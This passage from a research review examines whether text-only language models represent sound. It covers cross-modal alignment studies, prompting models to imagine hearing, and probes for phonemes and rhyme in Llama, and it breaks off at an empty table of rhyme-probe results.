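Work on cross-modal convergence in 2026 addressed a similar question, mostly with images instead of sound. Koepke and colleagues measured how much an item's nearest neighbours overlap between an image model and a language model. With ten neighbours, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 in larger collections, where ten neighbours are a finer test. It stayed stable when they used 1% of the collection as neighbours.

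Agreement did not collapse in the same way between two models with the same kind of input. As the collection grew to a million items, two language models still gave the same nearest neighbour about 60% of the time, and two image models did so 35% to 45% of the time. So the measure could detect fine structure that two models shared.

The 12-group illustration shows why this pattern suggests coarse agreement. Suppose two models agree only on which group each item belongs to, and each picks an item's k neighbours at random from its group. In a collection of n items, the fraction of neighbours they share will be about 12k/n. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, that fraction is 0.12, close to the measured 0.135. With k set to 1% of n, it is 0.12 at every size. But with k = 10 and 15 million items, it is 0.000008, about a thousandth of what Koepke and colleagues measured. Image and text models therefore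 agreed on something finer than a dozen groups, though perhaps on little of interest. In the examples Koepke and colleagues inspected, most of the surviving matches were near-duplicate images that their filter had missed.

Koepke and colleagues repeated this test with sound, comparing the language model Gemma-2-9B with the audio encoder Dasheng on up to 100,000 captioned clips from LAION-Audio-630k. As the collection grew, overlap again fell when the number of neighbours was fixed and stayed stable when it was 1% of the collection. This is the most direct evidence that text and sound agree mainly on coarse structure, but it is limited because they tried fewer models and smaller collections than for images. "Coarse" here can also be finer than broad categories such as instruments or machines, since the nearest 1% of a large sound collection could consist largely of dog barks.

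#### Order within a category, tested on images

Koepke and colleagues separated agreement between classes from agreement within them, but only for images. They used photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labelled classes, and had Google's Gemini describe each one at several lengths. They then listed the distances between all pairs of items in each model and computed the rank correlation between the two lists, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). A score of 1 means both models order the pairs identically.

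When Koepke and colleagues averaged the items of each class, so that only the relations between classes remained, an image model and a language model had a similarity score of 0.79. The least similar pair of image models scored 0.94. Across all individual images, the agreement between text and images was only 51% to 58% of the agreement between image models. They conclude that the two kinds of model share a coarse layout but arrange the details differently.

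They also reduced each model's vectors to the few directions along which the items vary most. The score between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B was 0.75 with three directions and 0.55 with all of them. Each model used the other directions consistently, so they were not noise, but the two models used them differently. Three directions are enough to separate a few broad groups, so this result favours the category reading for images.

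The scores within classes are harder to explain by shared categories alone. Within a single class, agreement between text and images reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between image models. If the models shared only categories, it should have been near zero. This is probably because each photograph had its own description, which could mention whether a dog was sitting or running. Ngo and Kim gave the language model only the name of a class, which doesn't distinguish one harp recording from another.

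The results for images therefore don't apply directly to the dispute about sound. An ImageNet class is about as specific as "harp", while the dispute is about whether "harp" is in the right place among the other instruments. The score of 0.79 between classes reflects both that kind of ordering and the much easier separation of animals from vehicles.

### Better captions and better baselines

Short captions can make two models look less alike than they are. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models with image models on several sets of captioned images, to test whether language models that did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also shared more neighbours with an image model. The correlation was 0.46 on short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of images with careful, detailed descriptions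 written by people. The DOCCI correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clean, informative text seems to matter more than length.

Their results also suggest that the shared structure in images goes beyond a division into a few groups. Neighbour overlap on the Wikipedia images collapsed under very strong compression and needed about 100 dimensions, whereas the centres of a dozen groups can differ along at most 11. This does not contradict the three directions that Koepke and colleagues found, because RSA compares all pairs of items, while neighbour overlap compares only the closest ones.

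Herbst and colleagues leave open whether any of this holds for other modalities. Koepke and colleagues found no clear rise in alignment with sound as language models improved, and suggest that the brief captions of audio clips may be the reason. A phrase like "the sound of a harp" gives only a class name, which is even briefer than those captions. The probe's scores may therefore reflect that wording as much as what a language model can represent when a text describes the sound in detail.

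How to set the zero point is a separate difficulty. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity measures give high scores to unrelated models simply because their vectors are long. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match inflates the score further. Their remedy is to shuffle which caption goes with which image, typically 200 times, and repeat the whole analysis each time. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, s is the real score and 1 is the maximum, the calibrated score is

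(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.30 shrinks to 0.07 if τ is 0.25.

This correction weakened the correlation between how capable a language model was and its score on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. For one such measure, linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Their tests used images and video, not sound.

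Koepke and colleagues accept the correction but dispute the conclusion. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, which by their measurements is still coarse. They think the agreement that remained after calibration is mostly about categories. *From Plato to Aristotle* offers a way to reconcile such results by arranging the criteria in a hierarchy, with full convergence at the top and neighbour overlap near the bottom. Evidence of overlap therefore cannot establish convergence.

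The main limitation of shuffling is that it cannot show whether the match reflects sound or only categories. Pairing captions with random images removes both shared categories and any finer match. A score above this baseline shows that the two models have something in common, but shared categories alone would be enough to produce it. Ngo and Kim's control, which shuffled the text vectors among all the names, has the same limitation.

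### Shared attributes

The match may reflect something other than categories or acoustic similarity. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that models align because they encode the same relations between objects and attributes, and represent each attribute as a direction in the vector space. The attribute features they extracted from the vectors often matched better across modalities than the original vectors did.

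For sound, this would mean that "harp" and "guitar" are close because both have plucked strings. This attribute is narrower than "instrument" and directly affects the sound, but a model can learn it as a fact about playing technique. A match based on such attributes would get many acoustic relations right without the model representing anything like pitch or loudness. It would probably miss that rain and applause sound similar, because their sources differ.

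Bangachev and colleagues also found that alignment in text models is higher for more common words, and they attribute this to noisier vectors for rare words. Uncommon sound names may therefore match poorly because their vectors are noisy, regardless of whether the match reflects sound or only categories.

### Training objectives and alignment

Mashiah and colleagues compared 53 encoders (24 for text, 14 for images and 15 for sound), looking for the cause of alignment in how each model is trained. They focused on augmentation, in which a model sees altered versions of the same item, such as two crops of a photograph or two wordings of a sentence, and learns to give them similar vectors. This removes details that belong to only one version, so the remaining information is more likely to be present in another modality too.

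They prove a version of this for an idealised case where two modalities share some content and each adds its own details. If both encoders do well enough at this kind of training, their spaces must align closely. If either does badly enough, the spaces cannot align closely. In an experiment with images, encoders that the researchers deliberately trained to do badly fell to chance.

On the sound datasets Clotho and AudioCaps, the best predictor of alignment was how well a text model kept paraphrases together. The amount of training text did not predict better alignment, with average rank correlations of −0.19 and −0.22. All 15 audio encoders were trained without labels, and the strong correlation between paraphrase handling and alignment barely varied among them. Such consistent results would be hard to get if the overlap between text and unlabelled sound were only noise. This supports the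 AudioMAE evidence with many more encoders. However, several of them, such as wav2vec2, HuBERT and WavLM, were designed for speech, so the concern about language in the audio data applies even more to them.

Another of their experiments, on images rather than sound, counts against the idea that human labels make the spaces match. They trained the same image network on the COCO collection in three ways, one using augmentation and two using COCO's labels. The version trained with augmentation aligned best with both text models they tried. If the shared structure consisted only of labelled categories, training on the labels should have worked at least as well.

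Ngo and Kim's finding that labels help is compatible with this. AudioMAE learned by filling in gaps, and they did not test an audio encoder trained with augmentation, so labels may work better than gap-filling but worse than augmentation. BYOL-A, one of the encoders in the later study, was trained with augmentation and without labels. If it matched text as well as PaSST does in Ngo and Kim's probe, the category reading would lose one of its main pieces of evidence.

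The link with training does not itself favour either reading. A paraphrase of "a dog barks loudly in the distance" should keep the dog, the loudness and the distance. A text model that handles paraphrases well may preserve all three, but neighbour overlap does not show which of them the audio encoder also preserves.

### Experiments that would separate the readings

The simplest test is retrieval within one category. ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 recordings, has 50 classes in five groups of ten, one of which is animals. One could train a probe on the other four groups, then test it on animal sounds with only the ten animal names as candidates. Chance accuracy@1 would be 10%, and chance accuracy@3 would be 30%. A probe that has learned only to tell the groups apart should score at chance, while one that has learned how text reflects pitch or roughness could do better. None of the candidate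 names would appear in training, so the probe's bias toward training names could not affect the result. The names should also share no words, since "female speech" and "male speech" may match partly because both contain "speech".

Shuffling the text vectors only within categories would provide the baseline that existing controls lack. "Harp" might then receive the vector for "trumpet" but never the one for "thunder". If the probe did as well with the shuffled vectors as with the original ones, categories would explain its success. Gröger and colleagues note that their statistical guarantees hold for grouped data only if permutations are restricted in this way.

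A third approach uses pairs for which category and sound disagree, such as rain and applause. For every pair of sounds i and j, one could fit the equation

text similarity = β₀ + β₁ · same category + β₂ · acoustic similarity

where "same category" is 1 or 0. If only categories matter, β₂ should be close to zero. The acoustic similarity should come from direct measurements, such as the spectrum and how quickly the sound starts, because an encoder trained on labels would bring the categories back in. The categories also need to be narrow enough. If "instrument" were the only one for music, β₂ could be positive merely because the language model separates strings from brass. AudioSet's hierarchy has up to six levels, so researchers could add a term for each. They would also need a term for how often two names occur in the same texts, since thunder and rain are close in text for reasons that have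 little to do with how they sound.

None of these tests would show whether the match captures differences between two recordings of the same thing, such as a nearby crack of thunder and a distant rumble. A test of that would have to give the language model a description of each recording detailed enough to distinguish them, and have the probe choose among descriptions of thunder alone.

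## Whether asking a model to imagine hearing changes its representations

Ngo and Kim's probe used one fixed phrase for each sound, and the language models read it once. A low score could mean that a model lacks information about the sound, or only that reading the phrase did not elicit it. Wang and colleagues examined the second possibility by asking text-only models to imagine hearing a scene and taking vectors from each model as it wrote about the scene. These vectors matched an audio encoder's vectors more closely than those taken with a neutral request. Asking the models to imagine hearing did not help when they only read the request and wrote nothing.

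### Vectors from reading and vectors from writing

A single-pass vector comes from reading. The model processes a prompt and a caption, m tokens in all, and the researchers average the hidden states h over those tokens and over the model's L layers:

z_read = (1 / Lm) · Σ_ℓ Σᵢ hᵢ^(ℓ),  i = 1, …, m

The alternative, which Wang and colleagues call a generative representation, comes from writing. The model continues the text for T more tokens, one at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. The hidden state at the hundredth new token therefore depends on the 99 before it as well as on the caption. The vector averages over this stretch:

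z_write = (1 / L(T + 1)) · Σ_ℓ Σᵢ hᵢ^(ℓ),  i = m, …, m + T

The sum starts at m because the model predicts the first new token at the last token of the prompt. The published formulas divide by slightly different constants, but this doesn't affect the comparison because cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's length.

Neither vector contains anything from the recording. If the caption mentions a dog and the model writes about an echo, the echo comes from what the model learned in training, and the recording may not have one.

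### Captions, encoders and prompts

The main language models were six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The audio encoder was BEATs, a self-supervised model trained on AudioSet. Wang and colleagues used 975 captioned clips each from AudioCaps and Clotho. For comparison, they ran the same tests on two sets of 1,024 captioned images, one from Wikipedia, using DINOv2 as the image encoder.

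The score for each pairing is its mutual nearest-neighbour alignment. With ten neighbours and 975 clips, the score expected by chance is about 0.01. Averaging over all layers avoids a search for the best pair of layers.

The "see" prompt was "Imagine what it would look like to see:" followed by the caption. The "hear" prompt was about what the scene would sound like, and a neutral prompt did not mention any sense. The neutral prompt was apparently also a request to imagine, since Qwen3 often began its reply by restating such a request.

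One caption described a batter, a catcher and an umpire awaiting a pitch. Qwen3-32B wrote about the batter's stance and the catcher's helmet and knee pads when the prompt used the word "see", and about the crowd, the batter's breathing and a bat tapping the plate when the prompt used "hear".

### What the "hear" prompt changed

In the main test, Qwen3-32B wrote 128 tokens per caption. Writing this text gave better alignment than only reading the caption, even with the neutral prompt. On AudioCaps, the "hear" prompt raised alignment with BEATs further, while the "see" prompt lowered it. On the Wikipedia images, the "see" prompt raised alignment with DINOv2 and the "hear" prompt lowered it.

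With single-pass vectors, alignment was worse with either prompt than with no cue. Part of that drop may come from the averaging, because every prompt adds the same words, and these make up more of the average when the caption is short. Two captions could therefore become neighbours partly because they have similar lengths. The model reads the caption after the request to imagine hearing it, so the request could have changed how the model processed the caption, but any such change was too small to raise the score.

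Wang and colleagues show the alignment scores in graphs without listing the values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. They found similar effects with models from the Llama 3 and Phi-4 families and with other audio encoders. The score uses ten neighbours out of 975, which makes it as coarse as the scores that Koepke and colleagues criticised. The "hear" prompt may therefore help the model sort scenes by what is making the noise without helping it represent how similar two noises are.

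#### Length

Alignment rose as the models generated more text, up to 256 tokens. Outputs of 32 or 64 tokens often did little more than restate the request. At 512 tokens, alignment could fall again, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the text drifting away from the caption. For example, Qwen3-32B's long "hear" reply about baseball also mentions a second game nearby and the acoustics of open-air stadiums.

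The opposite effects of "see" and "hear" also depended on length. At 256 tokens, either prompt gave Qwen3-32B better alignment with both encoders than the neutral prompt did. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because many sounds have visible sources. A description of how a snoring man looks will probably still show that he is asleep, which helps group his clip with other clips of snoring.

#### Model size

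Larger models aligned better with each encoder under the matching prompt. The vectors from "see" and "hear" also moved further apart. To measure this, Wang and colleagues drew a line from the average "hear" vector to the average "see" vector and found each vector's position along it:

v = (μ_see − μ_hear) / ‖μ_see − μ_hear‖,  sᵢ = xᵢ · v

The table gives two measures of how well these positions separate the prompts. Cohen's d is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen "see" vector lies further along the line than a randomly chosen "hear" vector, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1.

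| Qwen3 size | AudioCaps, d | AudioCaps, AUROC | Wikipedia images, d | Wikipedia images, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 3.14 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 3.10 | 0.98 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 14B | 4.11 | 0.99 | 2.34 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 4.52 | 1.00 | 2.65 | 0.97 |

These numbers show that the prompt changes the vectors, but not that the change is related to sound. The models often repeat the request, so much of the text contains the word "hear" or "sound", and that alone could make it possible to tell from a vector which prompt was used. The line also comes from the same vectors it is used to separate, which produces some separation by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

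The same vectors suggest that the models' default representations are more visual than auditory. At most model sizes, vectors from the neutral prompt were closer to those from the "see" prompt than to those from the "hear" prompt, even for AudioCaps captions, which describe sounds. Asking the models to "describe" instead of "imagine" weakened this bias in the largest model but did not remove it overall. Testing with a neutral prompt may therefore understate a model's ability to represent sound more than its ability to represent sight.

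#### Wording and layers

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with ten instruction verbs, including "explain", "consider" and "write". The pattern held overall, and "describe" could give higher alignment than "imagine". They tried few other wordings, so others might give higher scores.

Turning the instruction into a statement, such as "they imagined seeing…", gave much lower alignment. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were following an instruction and not just reacting to a sensory word. This makes sense if the effect comes from what the models write, because a model can continue a story about someone imagining a scene without describing the scene.

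The effect also appeared across the layers. Wang and colleagues wanted to rule out that the prompt only prepares the final layer to produce words about sound. But every layer processes the text the model has already written, so words about sound in that text could change the vectors at every depth.

### Why alignment is lower for sound than for images

Alignment was lower with the audio encoders than with the image encoders. Wang and colleagues suggest that BEATs learns low-level patterns such as frequency, rhythm and timbre, which correspond less directly to words than the objects and scenes that DINOv2 picks out. A version of BEATs trained further on AudioSet's labels aligned much better. CLAP, which was trained on captioned recordings, was among the best aligned.

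AudioCaps takes its clips from AudioSet, so the label-trained BEATs may have learned the labels of some test clips. That could exaggerate its advantage on AudioCaps but not on Clotho, whose clips come from a different source. As with AudioMAE in Ngo and Kim's experiment, the improvement could come from finer auditory distinctions or just from clearer categories.

The image and sound scores also come from different datasets, and brief audio captions may account for some of the gap, as Koepke and colleagues suspect. Herbst and colleagues tested the effect of caption length more directly with images. They shortened detailed human descriptions but kept the pictures the same, and alignment fell. Nobody appears to have run the same test with human descriptions of sounds.

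### Removing and changing the sensory words

If the "hear" prompt works through the text, editing the text should change the result. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to replace the sensory words in its 256-token replies with neutral ones while keeping the events the same. Alignment dropped significantly for both sound and images. They conclude that sensory language is necessary for the gain.

The published examples show that the rewriting removed more than sensory language. In the "see" reply about baseball, the batter, catcher and umpire became "three individuals" waiting for "an action to occur". This would make the scene harder to tell apart from many others, whether the encoder receives pictures or sounds. The "hear" example kept the three roles but reduced the specific noises to people "speaking, moving, or making noise". The drop after rewriting therefore shows that specific content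 matters, but not how much of it has to be sensory.

In a second experiment, the model rewrote its "see" replies as descriptions of sound and its "hear" replies as descriptions of sight, this time with 128 tokens. Each rewrite moved the vectors towards the encoder for the new sense and away from the other. In the baseball example, the model replaced the visual description with creaking leather, a murmuring crowd and the umpire's low voice. The effect of the original request to imagine seeing was therefore not permanent.

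Wang and colleagues reasonably regard this as evidence that the prompts causally steer the representations. But this evidence doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the instruction, because the rewriting prompt was also an instruction to describe the other sense. The model's internal state and its text changed together in both experiments.

### Latent structure or a richer description

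Wang and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of latent structure. In their view, a text-only model represents a caption as something that either visual or auditory evidence could have produced. The word "hear" makes the model continue as though the evidence were a sound, and its representation shifts accordingly.

A simpler explanation is that the model writes a longer description, and the similarity comes from the words in it. For example, the captions "a train reaches a crossing" and "a ship leaves the harbour" have little in common. If the model adds a loud horn to both, almost any program that compares texts will rate them as more similar, even if the model doesn't represent the horn's sound in any special way.

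Even on this explanation, the model has to know which sounds belong to a scene. It supplied the horn itself, and if it had added the wrong sounds, the captions would have had the wrong neighbours. Both explanations therefore imply that the model had learned something about sound before the prompt. They differ on whether its vectors resemble an audio encoder's in any way that the written words do not account for.

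Studies of images and video show that extra text can improve alignment without any request to imagine. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) reports that alignment between video and text improved by about 60% when the number of captions per video rose from one to ten. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that averaging the vectors of an image's captions improved alignment up to about ten captions. Koepke and colleagues found that the benefit of longer image descriptions levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Qwen3's best results came at 256 tokens, or very roughly 200 words.

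The comparison is imperfect because those captions came from people or models with access to the images. Each caption could therefore add new facts about the item, while Qwen3 could add only what is typical of such a scene.

Extra text might also help by making the exact wording of the caption matter less. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a raw alignment score mixes how well the models agree on the content of a scene with how sensitive the language model is to the details of the caption. One person may write "a dog barks" and another "barking from a large animal". A hundred words of elaboration could make the vectors for these captions more similar. This might explain why extra text helps even with a neutral prompt, but it does not easily explain why "see" and "hear" have different effects at the same length.

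### The 2026 follow-up

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, a follow-up by Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), examines the source of the gain from writing more closely. It covers images, proteins and reasoning problems but not sound, so it is relevant to the dispute only by analogy.

For the image tests, Qwen3-14B received the "see" prompt and wrote 128 tokens. The main score was CKA, which compares the whole arrangement of items, corrected so that unrelated vectors score about zero. In the final layer, the average over the written tokens scored 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the average over the prompt and 0.291 for the best single written token. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the average over the written tokens (0.154) than for the best single token (0.091).

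These numbers probably overstate the gap between reading and writing. The follow-up also reports that prompt tokens align best in the middle layers and written tokens in the late ones, so a comparison at the final layer favours writing. The 2025 experiments averaged over all layers, so this bias should affect them less.

Wang and colleagues ran two controls to test whether averaging alone could explain the gain. When they shuffled which caption went with which image, the advantage of averaging disappeared. When they shuffled the order of the written tokens and had the model read the result, alignment fell but stayed above chance, as one would expect if it depended partly on vocabulary.

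#### A phrase that adds no description

The best evidence for latent structure is that alignment can rise at a phrase that contains nothing about the scene. Qwen3-14B often writes that it should recall what it knows before it describes anything, and alignment tends to rise sharply at that point. Wang and colleagues switched off the model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning, and inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of its reply. Alignment spiked at the phrase, before the reply included any details of the scene.

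The hidden states can therefore become more similar to those of an image encoder before the model writes the relevant words. The caption was already in the prompt, so the phrase may have led the model to retrieve associated facts before writing them. But a spike at one point does not show how much of the final average comes from this retrieval and how much from the description that follows.

#### The same text in another model

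To separate the effect of the text from that of the model that wrote it, the follow-up had Qwen3-14B and a weaker model, OLMo3-7B-Think, read each other's replies. If the similarity comes from the words, a good description should increase it whichever model reads it.

How well a model's vectors aligned with the images depended largely on the text it read. OLMo3's vectors aligned better when it read Qwen3's text than when it read its own. Bad text also reduced alignment. OLMo3's text had errors, such as placing Dublin's Poolbeg power station near Toronto, and as Qwen3 read more of it, Qwen3's alignment first rose and then fell. Its alignment kept rising when it read its own text.

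However, the spikes at phrases such as "let me recall" disappeared when a different model read the text, so they seem to depend on the model writing the text itself. For images, then, the words explain much of the vectors' overall alignment, and the spikes are better evidence than that alignment of a change inside the model.

The corresponding test for sound would be to take the text that Qwen3 writes after "hear", remove the prompt, and give the text to another text model or average the GloVe vectors of its words. If alignment with BEATs rose as much as it did in Qwen3, the richer description would be enough to explain the effect.

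### Pitch without any written text

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, found auditory structure without asking the models to write anything. They gave each model a short phrase such as "The description of sound of musical tone 261.63 Hz" and took the hidden state of the last token at every layer. At each layer, they measured the distances between the tones and drew a two-dimensional map that preserved those distances as well as possible. They compared the distances and the map with those based on people's similarity judgements.

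In the middle layers, the tones formed a smooth arc in order of pitch, most clearly in Qwen3-4B. The ordering was weak in the early layers, and the arc became distorted in the later ones. This suggests that a model has some structure related to pitch before it writes, and that measuring only the final layer could miss much of it.

However, this structure may have little to do with sound. The prompt contains the frequency, and a model that represents larger numbers further along a line would also produce an arc. Singh and Chopra did not report a control that presented the same numbers as prices or weights. An arc also has no octave structure, which would distinguish pitch from an ordinary quantity.

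Together with the other results, this makes it hard to give a single score for how much auditory structure a model has. What the model has learned doesn't change during testing, but its vectors depend on the input text, the layer and whether it has started generating text. Ngo and Kim's scores for GPT-2 and LLaMA, for example, describe those models when tested in one particular way.

### Tests that exist only for images

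Wang and colleagues tested whether adding sensory words to image captions raises alignment even when the words don't fit. They added ten random visual attributes to each caption, drawn from a collection of more than 45,000. Alignment fell, and it fell further when the random words replaced the caption, so the words have to suit the scene. Wang and colleagues did not run the same control with sound words such as "buzzing" or "shrill", but there is no obvious reason to expect a different result.

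Another experiment tested whether the "see" prompt improves answers. A model with vision wrote captions for a set of pictures, and Qwen3-14B answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions from the captions alone. Telling Qwen3-14B to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14. The prompt did not improve its answers to arithmetic or translation questions.

In one example, the gain looks more like recall than imagery. The caption described skaters on a frozen river, and the question was whether the artwork was a painting. With the neutral prompt, Qwen3-14B answered no because the caption did not mention a painting. With the "see" prompt, it mentioned a winter landscape by the Dutch painter Hendrick Avercamp and answered yes.

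In a third test, Qwen3-32B rewrote image captions after a "see" or a "hear" prompt, and an image generator made a picture from each. The pictures from "see" captions looked more like the original images. The generator received only the text, so the difference must have come from the wording. This is partly because the "see" captions often stayed close to the original caption, while the "hear" captions replaced visual details with sounds.

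Yoo and colleagues and Ok and colleagues have done the closest work on sound, but their systems supply auditory information from outside the language model, so they do not test whether asking the model to imagine a sound is enough. One could give a text-only model the pitch questions from AuditoryBench++ with and without an instruction to imagine hearing both instruments. Fine-tuning greatly improved Qwen2.5's answers to those questions, so its original answers left plenty of room for a prompt to improve them.

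## How words are pronounced: probes for phonemes, rhyme and syllables

Probing for pronunciation is a separate test of what a text-only model learns about sound. It is easier in one way, because a word's spelling partly shows how to say it. It is also less direct, because a model could learn which words rhyme without learning anything about the acoustics of speech.

English spelling is an unreliable guide to pronunciation. "Night" rhymes with "kite" although their endings are spelled differently, while "cough" and "tough" end in the same letters but don't rhyme. Tokenisers can also hide a word's letters. If "night" is a single token, the model receives only the number of an entry in its embedding table, which doesn't indicate that the word has five letters or ends like "light". The model has to learn the token's spelling and pronunciation from the text around it.

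Language models can learn a lot about pronunciation from text. Poets put rhyming words at the ends of lines, people misspell words the way they sound, and writers choose "a" or "an" by the first sound of the next word. Dictionaries print pronunciations in phonetic symbols, and rhyming dictionaries list which words rhyme.

*PhonologyBench* (2024) tested what models had learned from all this by scoring their answers when they transcribed words into phonemes, counted syllables and produced rhymes. Later researchers looked for representations of pronunciation inside the models, and some also edited the representations their probes had found to see whether the output changed. The work on matching recordings to names did not include this editing step.

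### Phonemes in Llama's embedding table

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small text-only model. They trained a linear probe to predict, from a word's embedding, which of 44 English phonemes the word contains. The probe has one row of 2,048 weights for each phoneme. It ignores the order of the phonemes, so "cat" and "tack" have the same correct answer. The correct answers came from WikiPron, a collection of pronunciations taken from Wiktionary.

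The probe predicted the right phonemes for about 96% of single-token words. The same kind of probe reached 42% when given a random vector for each word instead of its embedding. Because an untrained model's embedding table is also random, whatever the probe found beyond 42% must have entered the embeddings during training.

McLaughlin and colleagues do not mention holding any words out of the probe's training, and the 42% score with random vectors suggests that they did not. A random vector contains no information about a new word, so the probe could only have predicted much the same phonemes for every held-out word. If the score counts words whose phonemes are all correct, the probe could not have scored 42% that way, and most of that score must come from memorised training words. The 54-point gap is still good evidence that the embeddings contain something related to pronunciation, but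 96% probably overstates how well the probe would do on new words.

McLaughlin and colleagues did not report training their phoneme probe on a token's letters alone, which would show how much the embeddings add. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, cite earlier probing work which found that token embeddings contain substantial information about a token's letters. A probe that recovered the letters could guess most of the phonemes from them.

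### Changing a vowel by editing a vector

Each row of the probe can serve as a vector for its phoneme. McLaughlin and colleagues used these rows to test whether Llama relies on the same directions when it rhymes. They gave the model a prompt asking for words that rhyme with a given word, and changed that word's embedding E before the model processed it:

E → E + c(μ − ξ)

Here ξ is the vector for the word's own vowel, μ is the vector for a different vowel, and c sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the embedding E is (2, 1), ξ is (1, 0) and μ is (0, 1). With c = 2, the edited embedding is (0, 3). The probe's score for the old vowel falls from 2 to 0, and its score for the new vowel rises from 1 to 3.

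In the main example, the edit replaced the vowel in "leet" with the one in "let". As c increased, the model's predictions switched from words with the first vowel to words with the second. The model therefore uses something along these directions to choose a rhyme, which the probe's accuracy alone could not show.

Some edits passed through a third vowel. When McLaughlin and colleagues moved "store" from its own vowel towards the one in "let", small values of c produced words with the vowel in "leet". This happened with several starting words. They took it as a sign that the vowels have meaningful positions relative to one another, which led them to look for how the vowels are arranged.

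The published examples do not include a success rate over many words or a comparison with random edits of the same size. They also do not rule out spelling as the explanation. The vowel in "leet" is usually spelled "ee" or "ea" and the vowel in "let" is usually spelled "e", so a vector that changed the model's representation of the letters could produce the same switch.

### The head that carries the rhyme

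McLaughlin and colleagues then used activation patching to find the attention heads that use this information. An attention head is a component that copies information from one token's position to another, and each layer has several. The researchers ran the model on two prompts, one asking for a rhyme for "clean" and one for "track", and its top answers were "keen" and "back". They then copied one component's output from one run into the other and measured how far the prediction moved towards the answer from the run it was copied from. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means a complete switch.

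Attention head 13 in layer 12 averaged 0.48, while the next highest component scored 0.19 and the mean was 0.002. When the model is about to write its answer, this head attends to the word the model has to rhyme. McLaughlin and colleagues converted the head's output into the tokens it makes more likely, and these sounded like the end of that word. They call the head a "phoneme mover head".

Some of the promoted tokens came from other writing systems. For "plush", they included an Arabic token pronounced "sh", and for "clean", a Hindi token pronounced "een". This is perhaps the study's best evidence that the head encodes more than English spelling, because neither script shares letters with English. The model could have learned the correspondence from names and loanwords written in several scripts, but writers transliterate those mostly by sound.

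McLaughlin and colleagues also checked 100 runs by hand. They called the head's output coherent if at least five of its top ten tokens sounded similar to the target rhyme, and counted a run as successful if a correct rhyme was among the model's top ten predictions. The head's output was coherent in 80 runs, of which 55 succeeded, and incoherent in 18, of which none succeeded. (The published percentages add up to 98.) Coherent output therefore looks necessary but not sufficient for a correct rhyme, though the sample is small and judging whether tokens sound similar is subjective.

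Switching off this head and two others with nearly identical attention patterns made Llama stop producing rhymes as single tokens. Instead, it wrote a first letter followed by an ending, such as "l" and then "ush" to rhyme with "plush". Only some of the results rhymed. Llama rhymed normally if any one of the three heads was left on. One possible explanation is that the model has a second, cruder method that copies the word's written ending, and that the three heads normally provide a better one.

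### A vowel chart without a mouth

Phoneticians arrange vowels on a chart by tongue position. One axis runs from front vowels (as in "leet") to back vowels (as in "loot"), and the other from close vowels (tongue high) to open vowels (tongue low). Tongue position largely determines which frequencies resonate in the mouth, so the chart also roughly shows how vowels differ acoustically. If Llama's phoneme vectors had the same layout, that would be evidence that Llama represents how speech sounds relate to each other, beyond a list of the phonemes in each word.

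To see how the phonemes were arranged, McLaughlin and colleagues collected the phoneme mover head's outputs for 5,742 words and found the directions along which they varied most. They then plotted the probe's phoneme vectors along those directions. Front vowels tended to have positive values on the first two directions, back vowels had negative values, and central vowels were near zero. Vowels with the same front or back position mostly followed the vowel chart's order from close to open. On the third direction, voiced consonants such as /b/ differed consistently from their voiceless partners, such as /p/.

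Some vowels were not where their tongue positions would predict. The open front vowel /a/ appeared at the close end of the front vowels, and /ɪ/, the vowel in "sit", was too far out. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this is because English often uses these vowels in diphthongs, which glide from one vowel to another. They modified the vowel chart to fit Llama's layout and describe the result as the model's internal vowel model.

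The resemblance is suggestive, but spelling could explain much of it. English mostly writes front vowels with "i", "e" and "a", and back vowels with "o" and "u", so a model that grouped vowels by their usual letters would separate front from back without any information about sound. The order from close to open is harder to get from letters, but it involves only a few vowels in each group. The researchers also picked the directions partly by looking at which gave clear patterns, and they did not test how often a random arrangement would match the chart equally well.

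### Rhyme, phonemes and syllables in six models

Liao and Shi adapted the three tasks from *PhonologyBench* for linear probing and tested six models: BERT, GPT-2, GPT-neo-2.7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each probe on 80% of the data, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

For rhyme, they used 200 pairs of words that rhyme perfectly and 200 that do not. They excluded rhyming pairs with the same last three letters, such as "procrastination" and "verification", because a model could match those by spelling. The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent, first with normal spelling and then with a slash between letters, which makes the tokeniser treat each letter separately. "Start" is the embedding table, before any layer has processed the words, and "best" is the highest score among the six depths tested.

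| Model | Normal, start | Normal, best | Slashes, start | Slashes, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
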